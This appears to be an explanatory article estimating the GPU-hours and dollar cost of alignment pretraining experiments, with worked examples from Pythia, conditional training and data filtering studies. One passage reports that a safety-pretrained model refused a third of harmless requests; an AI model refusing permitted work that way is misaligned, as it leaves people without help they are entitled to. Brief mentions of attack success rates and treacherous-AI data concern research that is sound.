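# The computing cost of alignment pretraining experiments, and how to run them for less

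## What these experiments train and how computing is measured

Alignment pretraining is a branch of research on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers change the text or the objective used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, and then test whether the finished model behaves better, for example by deceiving less or producing less abuse. "Alignment" means the fit between a system's behavior and what people want from it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested several altered objectives in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, use the name for the study of how the choice of pretraining data shapes a model's dispositions.

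Most alignment research starts with a model that someone else has already trained. Alignment pretraining research often cannot, because it changes pretraining itself, the stage that produces the model and usually uses the most compute.

### Pretraining and the stages after it

A language model consists of a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed set of rules for combining them with an input. Small models in this literature have 124 million parameters and large ones have 6.9 billion. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is noise.

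The training software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Korbak and colleagues drew 1.95 million documents from a public collection called the Pile and obtained 3.32 billion tokens, or about 1,700 per document. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The software then works backwards through the model to find which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats this with new batches of text until it has processed the planned number of tokens.

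Pretraining can use so much text because nobody has to label it. But the objective rewards the model for imitating whatever the text contains. Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods, offensive comments, private information and buggy code among the things a model learns this way.

Midtraining, the next stage, is shorter and applies the same objective to better or more specialized text. In post-training, developers then train the model on example conversations, on pairs of better and worse answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's own attempts. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 150 billion of midtraining, plus 45 billion of post-training across the Olmo 3 family. Pretraining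 accounts for about 97% of these tokens.

### Why one study trains several models

The clean way to test whether stories about treacherous machines make a model more treacherous is to train two models from scratch, keeping everything the same except the stories. Comparing two existing models, one of which happened to train on fewer such stories, would reveal little about the stories' effect, because the models will also differ in size, in the rest of their data and in dozens of technical settings. There is also no reliable way to remove the influence of certain documents from a finished model's parameters.

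Each version is an arm of the experiment. A study with an unaltered baseline and one altered version has two arms, and if each needs 1,000 hours of GPU time, the study needs 2,000 hours before testing begins. Each further condition adds an arm, as does each repetition with a different random seed, the number that fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data. Without repetitions it is hard to tell a small effect from ordinary variation between runs, but Tice and colleagues did not have enough computing time to repeat theirs.

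Holding everything else equal takes some care. If a researcher only deletes a tenth of the documents, the filtered arm trains on less data as well as different data. Both studies named above therefore repeat some of the retained text to restore the token count. The arms then match in length, but the filtered arm contains more repetition, which seems unavoidable in filtering experiments.

Researchers can avoid training every arm in full in two ways. If the change being tested comes late in training, such as in midtraining, all arms can branch off from one shared pretraining run. A published model can also serve as the baseline if its developers have released enough detail for others to copy the procedure. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a study of model architecture rather than alignment, used Olmo 3 as its baseline and kept the older model's settings wherever possible so that the two could be compared.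 It also made a few other small changes, and each is another possible explanation for any difference between the models.

### Operations, GPU-hours and utilization

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Multiplying a parameter by an input and adding the product to a running sum takes two operations. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. Hardware makers often write it as "FLOPS", or "TFLOPS" for trillions, so it is easy to confuse with FLOP.

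GPUs, processors that carry out many such operations in parallel, do nearly all of this work. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether or not it is busy, so 8 GPUs reserved for a day make 192 GPU-hours. As an example from the upper range, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the initial pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter version took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, which comes to roughly 977,000 GPU-hours. Developers often convert such totals into dollars at market rates, but GPU-hours are better for comparing studies because rental prices change.

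No GPU works at its peak rate throughout a training run, because some of its time is spent waiting for data from its own memory and results from other GPUs. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that goes into operations the model requires. For example, a GPU with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s that performs 396 trillion of these operations per second has a utilization of 40%. At 20%, the same run would take twice as many GPU-hours.

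### The GPUs that recur

Three NVIDIA products recur in these studies: the A100, its successor the H100, and the GH200, which combines an H100-type GPU with an NVIDIA general-purpose processor. Training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, so the relevant peak speed is the one for 16-bit arithmetic.

| GPU | 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | Advertised 16-bit peak with sparsity | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
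| A100 | 312 | 624 | 40 or 80 GB |
| H100 (SXM version) | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB |
| GH200 | 990 | 1,979 | 96 or 144 GB |

The speeds in the third column assume sparsity, a hardware feature that skips parameters set to zero in a regular pattern. According to NVIDIA (2022), it doubles the speed of the standard operations, but ordinary pretraining has no such pattern of zeros and doesn't benefit. NVIDIA gives speeds with and without sparsity for the A100 and GH200, but the H100's product page lists only the higher figure, 1,979, with an asterisk. Anyone who uses that figure to plan a pretraining run will estimate half the hours it needs.

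"H100" is also the name of a family of GPUs. The NVL version has a peak of about 835 trillion operations per second, and NVIDIA's 2022 announcement gave a preliminary figure of 1,000 trillion for the SXM version, which some calculations still use. These differences matter less than the difference between generations. An H100 has about 3.2 times the peak of an A100, so at equal utilization 1,000 A100-hours do the same work as about 315 H100-hours. A total in GPU-hours therefore means little unless the GPU is specified.

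### Why cost grows with parameters times tokens

The standard type of model uses all its parameters to process every token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and in about twice as much work in the backward pass, when the software computes the corrections to the parameters. The total is roughly six operations per parameter per token, so doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the computing required, and doubling both quadruples it. This rule leaves out some smaller terms but is accurate enough for planning.

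A fixed number of operations can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find which balance gives the lowest final loss. In one of their three methods, they fixed the number of operations, trained models of various sizes up to that limit, and plotted final loss against size. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters for the budget and larger ones had trained on too little text. As the budget grew, the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens rose in nearly equal proportion. They estimated that the best amount of training text is 8.0 billion tokens for a model of 400 million parameters, 20.2 billion for 1 billion parameters and 205.1 billion for 10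 billion. These estimates led to the rule of thumb that 20 tokens per parameter is the "compute-optimal" amount.

The reason the ratio stays put lies in the formula they fitted to the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would incur, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little text. The budget fixes the product N × D, and under that constraint the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If the two exponents are equal, this reduces to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), so the best ratio of tokens to parameters does not depend on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives this derivation and notes that an exponent of about 0.35, with B about 2.85 times A, produces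 the familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same computing budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra computing to make the model larger. For ten times the computing, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens.

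Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, the size of each correction to the parameters, which normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, and partway through a long schedule the loss is higher than at the end of a short one. With this type of schedule, stopping a 100-billion-token run after 10 billion tokens to save compute yields a worse model than a run planned for 10 billion.

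The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than its fame suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues' third method put the best model for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, which by the six-operations rule implies about 60 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats 20 as a calibration based on real training runs, not as a direct result of the fitted formula. The finding that parameters and tokens should scale equally has held up better. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites other groups that found much the same, though one added that cleaner data lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

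Developers have deliberately trained many later models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 6.8 billion parameters, was trained on about 870 tokens per parameter. Compute-optimal training gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company that serves a model to the public also pays for every answer, and each answer costs more when the model has more parameters. Overtraining a small model can therefore be cheaper overall than training a larger one optimally. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls the result an inference-optimal model, where inference means running a model after training.

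That argument has little force for an experiment whose models will only be used to answer test questions. A different reason to train them for longer is that the models people use are heavily overtrained, and an effect that appears at 20 tokens per parameter may not survive at several hundred. How much extra computing to spend on narrowing that gap is a matter of judgment. Korbak and colleagues, who aimed at the compute-optimal amount, used about 27 tokens per parameter, and Tice and colleagues used about 80.

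These experiments differ widely in how much computing they need. By the six-operations rule, training one of Korbak and colleagues' models, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens, would take a single A100 about five and a half hours at 40% utilization. Tice and colleagues put each of their runs, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, at about 20,000 H100-hours. A Tice run has 56 times the parameters and 166 times the tokens of a Korbak run, so it required about 9,000 times as many operations.

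## How to estimate the GPU-hours of a training run

The GPU-hours of a run depend on how many operations the training requires and how fast the GPUs perform them:

GPU-hours = 6ND / (P × u × 3,600)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, P the GPU's peak rate in FLOP/s and u the utilization. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours. You can look up N, D and P for most published models. Utilization is harder to find and causes most of the error in an estimate.

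The steps are to find N and D, multiply, correct for what the factor of six leaves out, choose a utilization, and divide. If the developers reported their GPU-hours, the reader can check the estimate against them before converting it to money. The worked example is Pythia 6.9B. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports the A100-hours for each of eight sizes of open model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order.

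### Finding N and D

Pythia 6.9B has 6.86 billion parameters, of which 6.44 billion are outside the embeddings. The embeddings are two tables with a row for every token in the vocabulary. The input table turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output table turns the model's final list into a score for every possible next token. Reading a row from the input table takes almost no computation, but the output table is used in a full matrix multiplication, so strictly speaking N should count the output table but not the input table. Leaving out the input table lowers N by 3% for Pythia 6.9B, which a planner can ignore, but by 37% for the 70-million-parameter model, where the two tables hold 51.5 million of the 70.4 million parameters.

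Some newer designs store far more parameters than they use in multiplications. The largest model in *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) has 3.3 billion parameters by the paper's count but stores 5.5 billion, because it has additional lookup tables in alternate layers. Putting the stored total into the six-operations rule would overstate the model's operations by about two-thirds.

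D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. It equals updates × sequences per update × tokens per sequence. For Pythia, that is 143,000 × 1,024 × 2,048, or 299.9 billion. Biderman and colleagues also trained a second set of models on a version of the text without near-duplicates. This version had only 207 billion tokens, but the models trained on it about one and a half times, so D is the same for both sets.

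Text that doesn't count toward the loss still takes computing time. Ponkshe and colleagues inserted search queries and search results into their training documents and excluded the results from the loss. For the 3.3-billion-parameter model, the insertions raised the number of tokens to process from 64.0 billion to 99.8 billion. An alignment study that adds comments or warnings to its documents will also have more tokens to process, unless it removes as much other text.

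### Where the six comes from

Nearly all the work in a training run is multiplying matrices of parameters by lists of numbers. The forward pass uses two of the six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs 2ND operations for its forward passes.

The backward pass needs two matrix products for each one in the forward pass. The first gives how the loss changes with a layer's inputs, which is passed back to the previous layer. The second gives how the loss changes with the layer's own parameters, which is used to update them. Each takes as many operations as the forward product, so the backward pass takes 4ND operations.

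Applying the corrections takes perhaps another ten or twenty operations per parameter, but only once per batch. This is negligible, because processing a Pythia batch of 2.1 million tokens takes 12.6 million operations per parameter.

For Pythia 6.9B the total is 6 × 6.86 billion × 299.9 billion, or about 1.23 × 10²² operations.

### Attention and long contexts

Attention is the part of the model that lets each token draw on earlier tokens. Some of its work involves no parameters at all. In each layer, the model compares the current token with every token in the context, then takes a weighted sum over the same tokens. Each of these takes 2 × width × sequence length operations, where width is the number of values the model keeps for each token. Adding the two gives 4 × width × sequence length for the forward pass. The backward pass doubles that, as before, and the correction per token is

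12 × layers × width × sequence length

Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the correction adds 3.2 billion operations per token to the 41.1 billion from the six-operations rule, an increase of about 8%. With sequences of 16,384 tokens, the increase is about 63%.

A token can only use the tokens before it, so about half the comparisons between tokens are masked, and good attention software skips them. The percentages above count every comparison, so the actual correction is about half as large, or 4% at 2,048 tokens.

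The correction is proportionally larger for small models, because the parameter count shrinks faster than layers times width. The full correction adds about 43% for the 400-million-parameter model that Ponkshe and colleagues trained with 4,096-token sequences, compared with 23% for their 3.3-billion-parameter model.

Measured GPU-hours also rise with context length. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained a 259-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens at several context lengths. Training took 27.9 A100-hours at 512 tokens and 83.4 at 32,000, with most of the increase beyond 8,000. Training software usually packs several short documents into one long sequence, and by default a token can attend to unrelated documents that come before its own. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) blocked this in sequences of 8,192 tokens,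 and a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained 25% faster.

Papers don't always say which of these operations they count. Ponkshe and colleagues' figures for their web-text models match the six-operations rule with the input table left out and the full attention correction added. Their figures for the 360-million-parameter models, trained on Wikipedia, match a count that leaves out both attention and the embeddings, which is about half what the fuller rule gives. The Wikipedia runs took 316 hours on H200s, GPUs with the H100's peak speed and more memory. These GPUs ran at 11% of their peak by the published count and 21% by the fuller one. Anyone who borrows a utilization figure should check that its operations were counted in the same way as their own.

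### Recomputation and mixture-of-experts models

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, and keeping all of them can fill a GPU's memory. Activation recomputation saves memory by discarding most of them and repeating the forward pass, layer by layer, during the backward pass. This adds at most 2ND operations, for a total of at most 8ND.

Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia with recomputation switched on. For Pythia 6.9B, counting a second full forward pass and half the attention correction gives 8.31 operations per parameter per token. This is close to the multiplier of 8.32 measured for Deep Ignorance, a later data-filtering study with models of this size.

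Utilization, as defined earlier, counts only the operations that the model requires, so it excludes recomputation. A utilization of 33% from a run with recomputation already reflects the time lost to it. Combining that figure with 8ND would count the recomputation twice and overstate the hours by a third. An estimate based on 8ND should instead use the share of peak that the hardware achieves on all its work. For Pythia 6.9B, that share is about 44%.

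In a mixture-of-experts model, the layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few, so N should be the number of parameters active for each token. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) describe an Italian-English model of the same name, which they trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. It has 16 billion parameters in total but only about 3 billion active, because each token uses 8 of the 64 experts in a layer. They measured a utilization of 21% in pretraining. The formula gives about 191,000 A100-hours with 3 billion parameters and more than a million with 16 billion. The actual figure was about 235,000. Attention and the rounding of "3 billion" probably account for much of the gap between 191,000 and 235,000.

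### Utilization in practice

Training Pythia 6.9B took a reported 33,500 A100-hours, or 120.6 million GPU-seconds. Dividing the run's 1.23 × 10²² operations by this gives about 102 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 33% of the A100's peak of 312 trillion.

The 70-million-parameter model used 1.27 × 10²⁰ operations in 510 GPU-hours, which is 69 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 22% of peak. This overstates utilization because the operation count includes the input table, which makes up much of the model. Excluding the table gives 14%, or 18% with the full attention correction.

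In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) studied the order of training data by training models with Pythia's design and settings on the same amount of text. They also added two smaller sizes. Their GPU-hours are an independent check on Pythia's. The table gives both sets, with utilization calculated from 6ND, where N counts all parameters. Each model's hours cover one training run, and the Pythia total leaves out the Pythia group's retraining of the whole suite.

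| Parameters | Operations (6ND) | A100-hours, Pythia (2023) | Utilization | A100-hours, repeat (2026) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | – | – | 320 | 7% |
| 31 million | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | – | – | 350 | 14% |
| 70 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 510 | 22% | 530 | 21% |
| 160 million | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 1,030 | 25% | 1,140 | 23% |
| 410 million | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 26% | 2,730 | 24% |
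| 1.0 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 4,830 | 34% | 5,700 | 28% |
| 1.4 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 7,120 | 32% | – | – |
| 2.8 billion | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 14,240 | 31% | – | – |
| 6.9 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 33,500 | 33% | – | – |
| 12 billion | 2.1 × 10²² | 72,300 | 26% | – | – |

Increasing a model from 14 to 31 million parameters more than doubles the operations but adds only 30 hours. At this size the matrices are too small to keep an A100 busy, so the GPU spends much of its time moving data and starting the next operation. Shrinking a model below roughly 70 million parameters therefore saves much less GPU time than you would calculate from the formula.

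Width seems to affect utilization more than the total number of parameters does. The 1-billion model has fewer layers than the 410-million model but is twice as wide (2,048 versus 1,024), and its utilization is much higher. Utilization then stays level up to 6.9 billion parameters. The drop at 12 billion probably comes from communication between GPUs, since Biderman and colleagues had to split each copy of that model across four GPUs and used 256 in all.

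Elgaar and Amiri needed between 4% and 18% more hours than the original team for the same work, so published hours are probably a usable estimate for a model of the same design on the same type of GPU.

But small models don't always have low utilization. By the six-operations rule, the 259-million-parameter model in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* reached about 50% utilization at its shortest context, twice that of the next smaller and next larger Pythia models. It ran on only two A100s, so there was little communication between GPUs, and it used a newer version of the attention software. Some of Pythia's low utilization must therefore come from its setup rather than the size of its models.

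Later training stages can be much less efficient than pretraining. Ciarfaglia and colleagues measured 14% efficiency when they extended EngGPT2 to long contexts and 8% in midtraining, where their method of masking and processing the data slowed the GPUs. At 8%, the same computation takes 2.6 times as many GPU-hours as at 21%. A study that limits its intervention to midtraining still saves many GPU-hours, but somewhat fewer than you would estimate from token counts alone.

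### From one GPU to another

To carry an estimate across, multiply the old hours by the ratio of the speeds the two GPUs actually sustain:

new hours = old hours × (P_old × u_old) / (P_new × u_new)

At the same 33% utilization, Pythia 6.9B would take about 10,600 GPU-hours on H100s instead of 33,500 on A100s. But utilization is often lower on H100s. They do arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as A100s, but the gain in memory speed is much smaller, so it is harder to keep them supplied with data.

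The H100-hours that Gao and colleagues published imply a utilization of 21% for a model with 600 million parameters (776 hours for 160 billion tokens) and 26% to 28% for models with 1.6, 3 and 8 billion. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) gives round figures of 1,000 H100-hours for 1.3 billion parameters and 2,200 for 2.7 billion, each on 100 billion tokens, which implies 21% to 22%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), an alignment pretraining study, measured 382 trillion FLOP/s per GH200 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 415 trillion with a 3-billion one, or 39% to 42%. Its models were only slightly larger than those in *Optimal Splitting*, which ran at about half the rate, so most of the difference probably comes from software, context length and the machine.

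This range shows how far off a guess can be. Assuming 30% utilization for Pythia 6.9B on H100s gives an estimate of 11,600 GPU-hours, but the run would take 8,300 at 42% and 16,500 at 21%. Guessing the utilization can therefore make the estimate about 30% too low or 40% too high, even if N and D are right. For a model with a billion or more parameters on H100-class GPUs, 30% seems a fair starting point, but an application for GPU time should ask for more hours than the 30% estimate.

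Elgaar and Amiri also ran their two smallest models on the 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU from 2018. The 14-million-parameter model took 2.7 times as many hours as on an A100, and the 31-million-parameter model took 3.3 times as many. The conversion factor differed even though the two models had the same design, presumably because the smaller one used less of the A100's capacity.

Timing a few hundred updates on the machine that will run the training avoids guesswork. The GPU-hours are the seconds per update, times the number of updates, times the number of GPUs, divided by 3,600. Biderman and colleagues calculated their totals this way. For the smaller model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 50,863 updates at 0.70 seconds on 80 GPUs come to about 790 GPU-hours. This method doesn't require N, D or a peak rate. A short test won't reveal crashes or slow days on a shared machine, but it removes most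 of the uncertainty and uses only a few GPU-hours.

Reported hours can also be imprecise, because some papers give only a number of GPUs and an approximate duration. *Puro-2B* (2026), which compares the training costs of small models, estimated the hours for one family from two phases of "4–5 days" and two of "1–2 days". The estimate ranged from 30,720 to 43,008 GPU-hours, with the high end 40% above the low end. For its own model, *Puro-2B* used the measured training time of 22,514 hours on the RTX 5090, a consumer card.

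### From GPU-hours to money

The last step is to multiply the GPU-hours by the hourly price, which is about as uncertain as the utilization. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) puts the cost of pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens at about $26,000, assuming A100s at $1.50 an hour and 40% utilization. At the 33% utilization that Pythia 6.9B achieved, the same run would cost about $31,000.

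GPU rental prices used to fall as newer models came out, but in 2026 they rose. An H100 cost just under $2 an hour at the start of the year and nearly $3 by August, according to data from the price tracker Silicon Data in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions with specialized cloud companies stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate among 34 providers was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites another tracker, Ornn Data, for increases since January of 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the next-generation B200. A 35% rise from just under $2 gives about $2.70, which is close to the October transaction index.

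List prices are higher. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rate for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, effective 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. In July, IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) listed H100s for as little as $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces and as much as $12.29 at the largest cloud companies. Google charged about $11.06.

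The table applies some of these prices to Pythia 6.9B, at 10,600 H100-hours. The first row uses a planning rate of $1.75 per H100-hour, which was somewhat below the market price even in January.

| Price used | Dollars per H100-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Planning rate | 1.75 | $18,500 |
| Transaction index, mid-October 2026 | 2.74 | $29,000 |
| Median advertised rate, mid-October 2026 | 3.53 | $37,400 |
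| Nebius on-demand rate, October 2026 | 4.50 | $47,700 |
| Google Cloud on-demand rate, July 2026 | 11.06 | $117,000 |

A team that budgeted at $1.75 would have needed 57% more money by October at transaction prices, and about twice its budget at the median advertised rate. Long contracts are priced separately. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes an index, based on a survey of buyers and sellers, that covers terms from on-demand rental to five years. However, a single experiment rarely lasts long enough to justify a long contract.

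A newer GPU finishes a run sooner but doesn't necessarily make it cheaper. The web-text runs by Ponkshe and colleagues took 2,240 B200-hours, or about 770 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, which is nearly 1.9 times the best rate in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. In October, Nebius charged $8.50 an hour for a B200, also about 1.9 times its H100 price. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different software and context lengths, but it suggests that the price per operation was similar. The H200 is harder to justify for models of this size because it costs more than the H100 and has more memory, but does arithmetic no faster.

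Rental prices were still changing at the end of the year. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $9.52 for a B200 in the last week of November, and H100 and H200 prices also rose that week. At about the same time, Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reported that SpaceX was offering H200s for early 2027 at around $5, compared with $6.53 in recent transactions. Since December, S&P Global Energy has published daily price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, with separate figures for on-demand rental and for interruptible capacity, which costs less to supply. A budget in dollars should give the GPU-hours and the date and source of the price, so that someone else can update it.

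## What the studies on models up to 3 billion parameters cost

Training one model for these studies took from about 10 A100-hours to 6,300 GH200-hours. The low figure comes from a 2023 study of models that could do little more than continue a text. By 2025 researchers were training models of 1.7 billion parameters, large enough to answer a simple question or refuse a harmful request. One full-length run at that size uses as much computing as hundreds or even thousands of the early runs.

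### Six objectives at 124 million parameters

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining, at a time when developers usually waited until after pretraining to discourage a model from producing offensive or private text. The team trained models with the design of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, using the standard objective and five alternatives on each of three tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as names and phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide.

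Software scored every sentence or line of code in the training text. For offensive text, the score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the sentence was toxic. For the other two tasks, it was the number of violations per character. The reward R is the negative of the score, so a clean sentence has a reward of about zero and a bad one has a negative reward. The five alternatives use it differently:

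- Filtering removes documents whose average reward is below a threshold.
- Conditional training puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of nearly every sentence, depending on its reward. The model learns from all the text, and when the researchers later generate text with it, they start with the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training treats good sentences normally. For tokens in bad sentences, it maximizes log(1 − p) instead of log p, where p is the probability the model gives the token, so training makes those tokens less likely.
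- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's contribution to the objective by exp(R/β), where β is a constant that sets how much the reward matters.
- Advantage-weighted regression uses exp((R − V)/β), where V is a running prediction of the reward that the model learns along the way.

Both regression methods improved the scores only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable. The formula for reward-weighted regression suggests why it achieved little. On the toxicity task, the reward R lies between −1 and 0, and the researchers settled on β = 1. A sentence that is certainly toxic therefore still has a weight of exp(−1), or 37% of a clean sentence's weight, so the model keeps learning to imitate it.

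Conditional training worked best overall. The researchers generated 4,096 short texts with each finished model and scored them with the same software. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the standard model and 0.0011 with conditional training, a reduction of 92%. They measured general ability by how far each model's probabilities were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training had the best combination of the two measures on toxicity, and no other method beat it on both in the other tasks. Filtering produced the cleanest code, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks.

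The researchers also tested the usual order, in which developers pretrain a model normally and then finetune it, or train it further for a particular purpose. They took models trained normally on half or 90% of the text and used the alternative objectives for the rest. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when finetuning covered the last half and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The models pretrained with feedback also produced less bad output when another language model searched for prompts that would provoke it. On personal information, they became as bad after ten rounds of searching as the finetuned models were after one, though their scores were still rising at the end.

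One of these runs takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations by the six-operations rule. At 22% to 30% utilization, roughly what the smaller Pythia models achieved, that is 7 to 10 A100-hours. The six objectives and three tasks make 18 final runs, or 130 to 180 A100-hours. The finetuning comparison added 30 shorter runs (five objectives, three tasks and two lengths), which together processed about as much text as nine full runs. The total is about 200 to 270 A100-hours, not counting the search for good settings. A server with eight A100s could do this in 1 to 1.5 days, and it would cost $300 to $400 at $1.50 per A100-hour.

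This estimate assumes a particular GPU and utilization, so it could be off by a factor of about two. At the 50% utilization that *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* achieved with a 259-million-parameter model, a run would take only 4.4 hours. Even at double the estimate, this study would be far cheaper than any of the later ones.

Researchers can use a model this small to measure how often it produces offensive text unprompted, but it is a poor test of whether an assistant will refuse a dangerous request. Later work therefore applied the method to larger models. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google used similar markers in a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining text, with good results on toxicity. A later safety study used a variant of the method on models 14 times the size of GPT-2 small.

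### Filtering, rewriting and tagging at 1.7 billion parameters

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, copied the design and settings of SmolLM2, an open 1.7-billion-parameter model, but changed the training text. They first scored web documents from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful) using two classifiers, a 7-billion-parameter language model and a much smaller model trained for the purpose. They used the higher of the two scores for each document, which catches more harmful documents but also flags more harmless ones.

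The researchers left documents with a score of 0 unchanged. An 8-billion-parameter language model rewrote those with scores of 1 to 3 to put the sensitive material in context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. These rewritten documents came to more than 100 billion tokens. The researchers used documents with scores of 4 and 5 to make dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. They also turned the dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

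The last change was to add a tag for unsafe content, similar to the "bad" marker in conditional training. The researchers inserted it at random positions in harmful passages, up to 5% of the passage's length. When the finished model writes an answer, the software generates several candidate texts in parallel. At each step, it discards the half for which the model assigns the highest probability to the tag as the next token.

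All the models then had the same post-training, which included examples of refusals. Right after it, almost no attacks succeeded against any of them, whatever their pretraining text. The differences appeared when the researchers finetuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with no connection to safety. With unaltered pretraining text, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled) was then 38.8%. Adding the changes one by one gave these results:

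- Training only on documents with a score of 0 raised the rate to 43.8%.
- Including the rewritten documents lowered it to 33.6%.
- The refusal dialogues lowered it further, to 25.1%.
- The moral lessons brought it down to 20.0%.
- With the tags, and with the software discarding risky candidates, it was 8.4%.

Filtering alone therefore seems to have made the model slightly less safe, which the researchers attribute to its never having seen harmful text. The difference is five points, and some of it could be chance if each figure comes from a single pretraining run, as seems likely. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the drop from 38.8% to 20.0%. The further drop from 20.0% to 8.4% combines a change in training with a change in how the model generates text. The tags need to be in the pretraining text, because adding them only in finetuning left the rate at about 30%. None of these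 methods reduced general ability much, and all the models tested averaged between 42.7% and 43.5% over nine benchmarks.

Later tests were less favorable. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that the released model refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for the study's own models of the same size. Maini and colleagues had found no such problem on a different benchmark. Changing the post-training lowered the rate to 17.3%, but more attacks then succeeded. The later study also used one of the classifiers that Maini and colleagues had released and checked a sample of its results with a stronger model. Of 975 documents with a score of 5, the stronger model confirmed 2.7% as severely harmful and rated 61% harmless. The misclassified documents were typically safety data sheets and website ownership records. A filter with a cautious threshold may therefore remove mostly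 ordinary text.

The best guide to how much computing these models needed is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team. It trained models of the same design on 600 billion tokens. Each took 32 H100s "roughly 6-7 days", or about 4,600 to 5,400 GPU-hours. The six-operations rule gives 6.1 × 10²¹ operations per run, so utilization was between 32% and 37%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used the same design on GH200s and needed 790 GPU-hours for 100 billion tokens, which would be about 4,700 for 600 billion. The two figures agree well, given that the first is rounded to the nearest day.

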